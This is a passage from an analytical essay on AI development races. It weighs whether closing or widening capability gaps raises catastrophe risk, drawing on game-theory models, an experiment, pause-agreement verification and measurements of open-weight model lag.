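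Unsafe moves also put a player's own earnings at risk, because a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe. If every move was Unsafe, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules made a small lead very valuable. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 units, while the opponent gets less than 9.

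Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people facing a maximum risk of 90 percent to play more safely than people facing 60 percent. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect this. In its model, players copy whichever strategies earn the most. If the prize is large and near, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, safe strategies spread when the risk of a setback is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe strategies spread even though all players would do better if everyone played safely.

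Contrary to the prediction, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups. The other main hypothesis also failed, because people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and a simple comparison with either of the other groups gives a p-value of about 0.049 after correction for multiple tests. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) But 69 percent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

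The results about falling behind come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their hypotheses failed. The table shows how the opponent's last move and the player's position predicted an Unsafe choice. A positive coefficient means Unsafe was more likely.

| Analysis | Opponent's last move was Unsafe | Each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
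| Simple model, with first-round choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| Model with interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Model with interactions and first-round choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Type of model registered in advance | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The opponent's last move is the stronger predictor. Its coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the type of model the researchers preregistered, the effect is less than half as large and just misses significance at the 0.05 level.

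The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. Only one of the five analyses gives a significant result, and there, being a step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. In the simple models, players who were ahead even seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This may be partly because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so players who habitually choose Unsafe tend to be in front.

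The significant result also applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the same model's coefficients add up to 0.17 for each step ahead, so being behind was associated with fewer Unsafe choices. Participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, so rounds that followed two Safe moves were a minority. The paper's title overstates these results with the claim that falling behind *drives* unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the coefficients show only associations, because each player's position depended on both players' earlier choices.

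The design also makes it hard to draw conclusions about catastrophes. A participant who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe in every remaining round at no risk, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. This gave laggards a reason to choose Unsafe that a real developer would lack if its own system could cause a disaster. And a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if they could ruin others as well, or less careful if others would bear part of the loss.

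The players were also individuals earning a few pounds for about 20 minutes' work, not companies with safety staff, regulators and reputations to protect. A better test of catching up would give a randomly chosen player a head start, let the other close the gap in some races but not others, and have both players lose their earnings in any disaster.

### When a laggard gives up

A follower that is far behind might also stop competing. Economists have studied this in patent races, and models of AI races such as Gan's build on their work. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out. This happens when the leader can see what the follower is doing and respond at once, so the follower knows it will never get in front. If the follower can jump ahead before the leader notices,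 or through a lucky discovery, it has a reason to stay in the race.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies a race in which luck affects each firm's progress. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 20. A follower with a 10 percent chance of winning expects to gain only 10, so it gives up. If a better model raises its chance to 40 percent, it stays in, and the leader has to keep working hard.

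On this account, catching up restarts a race that had almost ended. A large gap discourages the follower, which reduces the number of developers with dangerous systems, and it lets the leader slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite similar research in which competitors concede when they learn they are far behind, which lowers the risk. Gwern's suggestion that two AI companies could deter newcomers by holding improved models in reserve relies on the same effect.

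These results are compatible with those of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, because the loser of a patent race can usually quit and lose only what it has spent. A competitor that sees a rival's victory as almost as bad as disaster loses much more by quitting. A chatbot company that falls far behind might switch to a different product, but a government that fears for its security might look for a shortcut. The less likely a risky shortcut is to work, the more likely even a hostile laggard is to wait.

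In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found an inverted U in data on British firms. Innovation rose as competition increased from a low level, then fell when competition became very intense. Fernández Domingos and Han cite this result as a reason not to assume that more competition always speeds up innovation.

Fierce competition makes closely matched firms innovate harder but discourages firms that are behind. Suppose that two evenly matched firms each earn 10 when competition is mild, and that a firm that moves ahead earns 30. Innovating is then worth 20. If fierce competition reduces the profits of evenly matched firms to 0, innovating is worth 30, because it is the only way to escape the price war. A firm that is behind can raise its profits from 0 to 10 by catching up when competition is mild, but it gains nothing by catching up when competition is fierce.

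If AI works the same way, a gap-closing release could make the follower less tempted to gamble but also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, because two evenly matched developers would each try to get ahead again. But Aghion and colleagues counted patents, and it is hard to tell from a patent count whether firms were making their products more powerful, cheaper or safer. Evenly matched AI developers could put some of their extra effort into reliability or lower prices instead of new capabilities.

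### Does competition reduce investment?

Catching up might also reduce the money available for AI. The pseudonymous writer bhauth used this argument to defend the release of Claude 3 in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post from April 2024. If OpenAI had the only top-quality model, it could charge high prices, and investors would pay a lot for a share of its future profits. If several companies have comparable models, investors don't know which will win, and the companies can all expect lower profits.

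Bhauth compared a world in which investors give X billion dollars to OpenAI with one in which they give X/3 billion each to OpenAI and Anthropic. If X is 30, total investment falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the largest budget falls from $30 billion to $10 billion. The smaller total would slow the whole industry. The smaller maximum budget could also delay the next frontier model, because a single company needs a lot of money for a very large training run.

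A commenter asked whether this implied that competition leads to worse products. It could, if the best product requires the largest budget. But a monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to spend money on a better model. If it earns 10 from its current model and would earn 15 from a better one, the better model is worth only 5 to it. A newcomer that would take over the whole market with the better model gains 15, so it would be willing to spend up to three times as much. Bhauth's argument is about how much money a company can raise, but a company that can raise more won't necessarily build faster.

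Lower investment also doesn't guarantee more safety, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms shift towards speed when more of them share the resources. Suppose that in the earlier example with 120 units, going from two firms to four also cuts the industry's total by a third, to 80. If the four firms still put two-thirds of the total into speed, that comes to about 53 units, compared with 60 for the two firms, so AGI might arrive later. But each firm spends less than 7 units on safety instead of 30, so AGI would be more dangerous when it arrived.

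Investment since 2024 doesn't fit the idea that close competition keeps funding low. *Two Anthropics*, a blog post on Anthropic's finances, reports a $3.5 billion funding round in early 2025 and a $30 billion round in February 2026, and describes the later one as the second-largest technology funding round on record. The later round was more than eight times as large as the earlier one, even though Anthropic had become a close competitor to OpenAI.

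The post also describes what happened when DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to the American leaders with a cheaper model in January 2025. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17 percent in a day. That same day, the investment firm Lightspeed sent Anthropic the first $1 billion of the $3.5 billion round. Nvidia's fall suggests that a gap-closing release can make investors expect lower profits, although some may just have thought that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Lightspeed's payment is weak evidence of confidence, since it had presumably agreed to invest before that day.

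This evidence doesn't completely refute bhauth, because OpenAI might have raised even more as a monopolist, and one company's funding rounds don't show the industry's total. But demand for AI grew so fast that competition could cut the profit on each sale without making the business less attractive. *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in each of three consecutive years. If a company's revenue grows tenfold while its profit margin halves, its profit still grows fivefold. Competition may also have attracted investors who would not have backed OpenAI, or who feared being left without a stake in any leading developer.

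Bhauth's argument may work better when progress is slow. *unit economics vs the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slower progress gives low-cost competitors more time to catch up. If the best models also need more computing power for each answer, developers face pressure to compete on price instead of capability. AI could then become a commodity like electricity, widely used but with profits of perhaps 3 percent, which would leave developers with less money for the next frontier model. Cheaper models would also give more people access to existing capabilities. And since this pressure on profits depends on slow progress, it would weaken as the frontier moved faster.

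Bhauth acknowledged that having more companies at the same level might make it harder for them to agree to stop. He dismissed this concern because he saw no prospect of such an agreement and expected any pause to come from governments. That view was reasonable in April 2024, but it is harder to defend now that Amodei has called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

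## Does a lead give its holder room to slow down?

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, but one with a lead has some time to spare. If developer A is six months ahead of developer B, A can spend up to six months testing a dangerous model, or working on safety before it builds the next one, and still finish first. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe therefore value a careful company's lead for the time it provides. On this view, B takes away that time when it releases a model that closes the gap, and A gains more time by pushing the frontier.

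The earlier worked example gives a rough value for the reserve. With a cumulative hazard of 0.2 that falls by 3 percent for each month of preparation, six extra months of preparation lower the chance of catastrophe from 18.1 to 15.3 percent. If B halves the gap, A has only three extra months, and the chance is 16.7 percent. B's release therefore adds 1.3 percentage points of risk without raising the frontier, assuming A would have spent the whole lead on safety.

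However, A can't make up for this by pushing the frontier. Suppose A will reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and B in month 15, so A can hold its model back for three months before B catches up. If A hurries and reaches the capability in month 9, its lead grows to six months. But B still reaches it in month 15, so the world has no more time to prepare. A has the finished model for three more months, which helps only if safety researchers learn more from it than they would have learned without it. If B copies some of A's methods and reaches the capability in month 13, everyone has two months less to prepare.

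Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* nevertheless recommends hurrying at first. It imagines a developer called Magma that wants above all to avoid extreme risks. Until AI makes AI software research more than three times as fast, it recommends that Magma expand its capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety budget on warning others about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building very strong security. A long coordinated pause is one of Magma's later options. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* also counts successful but careful AI projects among four ways to reduce risk, though it concedes that many of its readers assume such projects do more harm than good.

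### How long does a lead last once its holder stops?

A lead can last longer than its length in months suggests, because followers progress partly by copying and have less to copy as they catch up. Suppose B is 60 points behind A and gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying A's methods. At that pace, B would reach A's present level in six months. If A stops, however, B's gains from copying shrink with the gap, falling to 4 points a month once the gap has halved, and B needs about 12 months to catch up.

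*Agreements Have a Clock* gives the formula for this, T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month (8/60 in the example) and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops (4 in the example).

The leader has much less room against a rival with equal resources. In the same paper's calibration, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. It needs less than six because it has today's compute, while the leader had less when it made the same progress. Two well-funded American companies probably resemble this case more than the one in which the follower progresses mostly by copying.

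The calibration takes its main figures from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. The example's figures are all judgements rather than measurements. It assumes a lead of four to eight months, which would take a follower about 12 months to close if the leader stopped. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

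*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the fall from 75 to 40 percent is the benefit of a 12-month pause. On that assumption, each month of the pause removes about 0.073 of cumulative hazard, roughly twelve times as much as a month does in the worked example above.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe for various policies the leader might adopt while the follower keeps racing. In the first column of results, the danger ends when either side reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. In the second, each side continues until it reaches that level.

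| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both sides finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| 12-month pause that funds safety research | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to customers | 71 percent | 96 percent |
| Slow throughout, with 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety | 41 percent | 86 percent |
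| Monthly ceiling on the leader's own risk | 97 percent | 99 percent |

A pause helps far more if the leader uses it for safety research, but even then it achieves little if the follower builds the same dangerous systems with weaker precautions. If the leader shares its results and the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the chance of catastrophe with a pause falls from 94 percent to 47 percent.

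The risk ceiling makes things worse because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous. The follower then gets close to the leader when both are highly capable, and adds its own hazard for longer. A lead is therefore more useful if its holder slows down early, although the clearest evidence of danger comes late.

### What do the AI Futures scenarios do with the lead?

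In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, governments rather than one company create the time to slow down. The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing in 2029 not to race, pausing in 2035 when AI is at the level of the best human experts, and resuming in 2040.

This is Plan A. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* lists the alternatives as sabotaging China's programme (Plan B), using some of the lead for safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and stopping indefinitely (Plan S). Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, had already sorted responses to misaligned AI into plans A to D in a 2025 essay. The reserve argument belongs to Plan C, which needs a willing leader but no treaty. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice, which its originators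 call a very rough draft, for a responsible company in that position.

The authors doubt that Plan A will happen. Rodriguez and Cox report a probability of 5 to 20 percent for something like it, and say that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, expects roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, though he still prefers it to the alternatives. The authors think inspectors could verify such a deal partly because about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare.

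A joint pause has an advantage over a pause by the leader alone because it preserves the leader's lead. In the calibrated model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the danger ends once either side finishes. The leader could not safely pause that long alone, because the follower would overtake it after 12 months.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In the paper's illustrative numbers, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, a secret advance that nobody responds to is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1.0. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time to restart the race, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

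Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs less time to catch up with the frozen leader. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in. Inspectors therefore have to catch it faster, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to 25.5 months, while halving the cost of monitoring instead extends it to about 32 months. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, limits on compute or some other safeguard.

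### When would a profit-seeking leader slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh ask when a firm would pace its development without any treaty or law. In the model described earlier, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and the safety threshold rises at speed g. A firm's profit is exp(αx − βy), where x is its own capability and y is its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability earns 22 percent more and its rival earns about 10 percent less. If both gain 0.1, both earn about 10 percent more. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

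The hazard depends only on the frontier, so a follower adds none by catching up. In the simplest version, it is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. Suppose g is 0.5 and two tied firms are exactly on the threshold. If both advance at half speed, they stay safe and their profits grow at a rate of 0.5. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1 but they face the hazard. There are three cases:

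- **Hazard below 0.5.** The firms race. Racing pays both of them better than pacing, and either firm can secure that payoff by speeding up alone. The general cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing together.
- **Hazard between 0.5 and 1.0.** Pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. Both would earn more by pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both race.
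- **Hazard above 1.0.** A leader on the threshold slows down even if its rival never will. Its rival advances at the same speed either way, so slowing costs the leader profit growth at a rate of (1 − g)α, which is less than the hazard it avoids.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by staying on the threshold. If g rises to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

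In the middle case, a leader will let the follower catch up only if it expects the follower to then pace alongside it instead of racing on. Fudenberg and Koh give an example equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, with a discount rate of 3 and a leader that is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it stays on the threshold, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time, where a unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain 1 in capability. Waiting is worth 0.370 times the current rate of profit if both firms then pace together, but only 0.340 times if the follower races on.

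A larger lead makes this leader less willing to slow down, the reverse of what the reserve argument assumes. If the leader is 0.4 ahead, the follower needs 0.8 units of time to catch up. The leader gives up more profit while it waits, and the benefit of pacing together comes later. Waiting is worth 0.339 even if the follower can be trusted, so the leader keeps racing. The table applies the same formulas to other hazards.

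| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain | Largest lead the leader will give up | Longest secrecy that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Racing | None | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Any | Any |

The last column covers the version of the model in which rivals see each other's progress only after a lag. A firm that secretly speeds up keeps its lead when the race begins, so the threat of a race deters it less. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is possible only if the lag is no longer than 0.09 units. With a lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every hazard, because a firm that slows down alone can't lower a frontier that its rival sets.

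In this model, a frontier-pushing release does the most harm if it takes the frontier well above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms will pause only if the frontier is within about 0.06 of the threshold. Any further, and they would have to forgo growth and live with the hazard for too long before safety caught up, so they prefer to race forever. One large jump could therefore end restraint that many small steps would have preserved. A gap-closing release brings the firms closer to a tie, where they can pace together.

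This model excludes the main danger in the 2013 race model. Its safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, so a leader under pressure can speed up or slow down but can't cut its testing or move staff out of safety research. A real leader could also make those cuts, and the harm from closing a gap might come from them.

The firms also tolerate a lot of danger, because a catastrophe costs them only their own future profits. If pacing would reduce profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, they race whenever the hazard is below about 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they counted any of the harm to the rest of society.

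### Why do the models disagree about large leads?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states in which a large lead helps its holder to be careful. Each state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its system as safe as possible, which slows its progress. Suppose pausing sets a state back 15 points. A state that is 25 points ahead can pause and still win, but one that is only 5 points ahead would lose if it paused.

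The result depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be. If both think it would be bad enough, both pause. If the leader fears a catastrophe more than the follower does, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake. When the two are almost level and neither fears a catastrophe enough, both race, because each hopes to win by cutting corners. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing attractive in more cases.

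The two models differ in what a leader loses by waiting. Roussel and colleagues assume a single prize at the end, so a state far enough ahead can slow down and still win all of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead, and it must give up its lead to slow down. An AI company that sells a new model every few months is in the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. If it believed that the next system would settle the competition, it might instead be in the one Roussel and colleagues describe.

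Roussel and colleagues also treat a pause as a fixed handicap that a large enough lead can absorb. A real pause uses up the lead month by month, and the leader has to decide repeatedly whether to keep pausing. Their preprint offers a reason for states to stop, but little guidance on how long a company could wait without losing its lead.

### What have developers promised to do with a lead?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A leader that believed this promise could slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough, and a company that trusts its own safety work more than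 anyone else's may never find a project that qualifies.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is reasonable if the rival will race anyway, because pausing would not hold back the frontier for long and would leave the rival in front.

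If every developer adopted the same condition, it would bind at most one of them at a time. When the top two were close, as they usually have been in recent years, it would bind nobody. A gap-closing release could therefore remove the leader's obligation to pause just as the race tightened. Secrecy makes this worse, because if A and B each suspect that the other has a better unreleased model, both can conclude that they have no lead.

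Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposes three steps to reduce dependence on any one company's lead: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to start with that step, which is that evaluators who report on unreleased models reduce how long a company can secretly break an agreement.

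Outside evaluators would not be enough at every level of risk, because companies in the model that see too little danger race even when they can observe each other perfectly. Amodei's other two steps, or a law, would have to change what those companies gain by racing.

Two months earlier, in July, more than 1,300 people working at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says that democratic governments should decide the pace, not any single lab or company. That position is hard to fault, but it also gives a company a reason not to slow down before a government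 tells it to.

Critics suspect that established companies want pacing for commercial reasons. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Because a joint pause preserves the leader's position, the leader's support for one is weaker evidence of concern about safety than a costly unilateral pause would be.

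### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

A company with a six-month lead could use the time to test its model, serve more customers or train a better model. Only testing reduces risk directly. The other two bring in money at once, and a longer lead lets the company charge more while it lasts. Leads among the top developers have also been short, so a company can seldom be sure it will have the time it plans to use. The pauses OpenAI announced in 2026 followed problems with its own agents and don't show that it was using a lead to slow down.

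The value of a push by a careful leader depends heavily on this choice. In the earlier example of a capability that arrives three months early, the chance of catastrophe fell from 18.1 to 15.7 percent if the developer kept its original release date, and rose to 22.0 percent if it released immediately. If those are the only two possibilities, the push reduces risk on average only if the developer is at least 62 percent likely to keep the date.

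If the developer would never shorten its usual three months of testing, the worst outcome is only 18.6 percent and the required chance falls to 17 percent. A firm minimum for testing therefore justifies the push better than a general intention to be careful. The developer would also have to keep to that minimum after a competitor had caught up and the lead that was supposed to allow time for testing was gone.

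## How fast do followers catch up, and what spreads with them?

A leader's head start depends on how soon others match its best model. Epoch AI identified the top-scoring model on its Capabilities Index at each date from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen other models then led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those 17 leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. The first was held by Claude 3 Opus, so on this index its release, which people argued over in 2024, did push the public frontier.

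A developer can stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks by beating its own record. OpenAI held the record for about seven months in 2025, during which GPT-5 beat o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro then beat GPT-5. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, although the scores had uncertainty ranges 9 or 10 points wide.

Close rivals can still catch up quickly. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 on the index, five points above Anthropic's best-scoring model. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out 47 days later and scored 161.0. The actual gap in April may have been smaller, because Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, which has no score on the index.

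### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models usually take longer. Epoch AI's estimate of four months covers January to May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of estimates from resampled test scores. This standard is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

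The six-month figure fits better with the average gap of 8 points. The record rose by 11.3 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and at that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about six months.

Two government bodies have made their own estimates of the lag. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. The best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the networks as one released almost seven months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and had tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. The table adds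 newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
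| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

There is no clear trend in these numbers. The gap narrowed on AISI's cyber tests, where AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose slightly from three months, its average for the period from 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, have trailed American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

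Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because their developers seem to tune them more heavily for widely used tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, all three scored between 90.9 and 92.9 percent. Some of the difference between the two tests' results probably arises because GPQA has become too easy to separate these models.

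The size of the gap also depends on which skill is measured. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse than the most recent leading models at cyber tasks. The second result is more relevant to the risk of cyberattacks.

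The public comparisons all leave out models that nobody outside the developer has seen. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model released four months ago, and the closed model's developer had finished it three months before releasing it. The true lag is seven months if the follower released its model as soon as it was ready, but four if the follower also waited three months. The measured lag can therefore be too short, or too long if the follower waited longer than the leader, although leading companies have more reason to hold models back.

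### How a frontier release helps followers

A frontier-pushing release helps competitors catch up, partly by showing them that an approach works. OpenAI had kept its reasoning models secret for months before it released o1-preview in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 became the first really capable open reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the machine-learning tasks in that analysis. The timing fits the idea that DeepSeek moved faster once it knew what was possible, but it may already have been working on reasoning when o1-preview appeared.

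Competitors can also learn from a model's outputs through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. This is often cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch, but it works only for questions that the stronger model will answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This could be because American developers block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of a dangerous skill to other developers.

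Methods also spread through publication, as Google's transformer did. Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a product, as one outsider did with OpenAI's text-insertion feature.

Staff who leave a developer also take knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI and soon trained the first Claude. Withholding a release can't prevent this, since the people who leave have already worked on the model.

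How much a competitor learns therefore depends on what the leader does with its model:

- If the leader keeps it secret, competitors learn only from leaks and from former staff.
- If the leader announces it but restricts access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, competitors also learn that the result is possible.
- If the leader sells access, they can collect its outputs, except where safeguards block them.
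- If the leader publishes the weights, they have the model itself and can build on it directly.

Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the share from two guesses by the AI Futures Project, the length of the lead and the time a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped (12 months). In the paper's simplest calculation, copying accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress if the lead is six months. The share is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead, so the estimate depends heavily on those guesses.

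A jump by the leader can also speed up the follower. In the earlier example, the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 8 of them from copying. The leader also gains 10 points a month, so the gap stays at 60. If the leader then jumps an extra 15 points, the gap widens to 75. Copying still closes the same fraction of the gap each month, so it now supplies 10 points, and the follower at first gains 12 points a month. The follower closes half of the extra distance in about five months and eventually closes almost all of it.

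On these assumptions, a 15-point push eventually raises the follower by 15 points. Counting only the leader's new model would miss a later gap-closing release that the push helped cause.

Some followers arrive too soon to have caught up by copying. In April 2026, AISI saw two of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In CAISI's later tests, Mythos Preview was better at turning known software flaws into working attacks, scoring 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7, while GPT-5.5 solved more hacking puzzles, 70.5 percent to 65.6 percent.

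OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, because training and testing a new model takes months. More likely, two companies with similar resources reached a similar level independently. If so, Mythos Preview brought some of these skills forward by only a few weeks, though its advantage in building attacks may have lasted longer.

### From one developer to many

Capabilities would spread even if nobody copied anyone, because the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and better chips and methods cut the cost by two-thirds a year. Three years later, a developer can train an equally good model for about $37 million, which far more organisations can afford. But a company that still spends $1 billion gets 27 times as much for its money as before, so it will probably reach the next capability first.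 Pilz, Heim and Brown describe both the wider access to existing capabilities and the biggest spenders' continued discovery of new ones.

Running a model gets cheaper too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier.

The leader's continued advantage protects people from some dangers more than others. A company with the best model can look for software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, so a lasting lead helps defenders. A lead helps much less against a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, because that model would be just as dangerous if a far better one existed, unless someone had already used the better one to develop a vaccine or some other defence.

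Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first arrival and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. Defenders can use this time to repair software, install monitoring or change how they work, but only if they know about the capability. Outsiders get no warning if the developer keeps the model completely secret, but the developer can give selected defenders a head start by sharing it with them.

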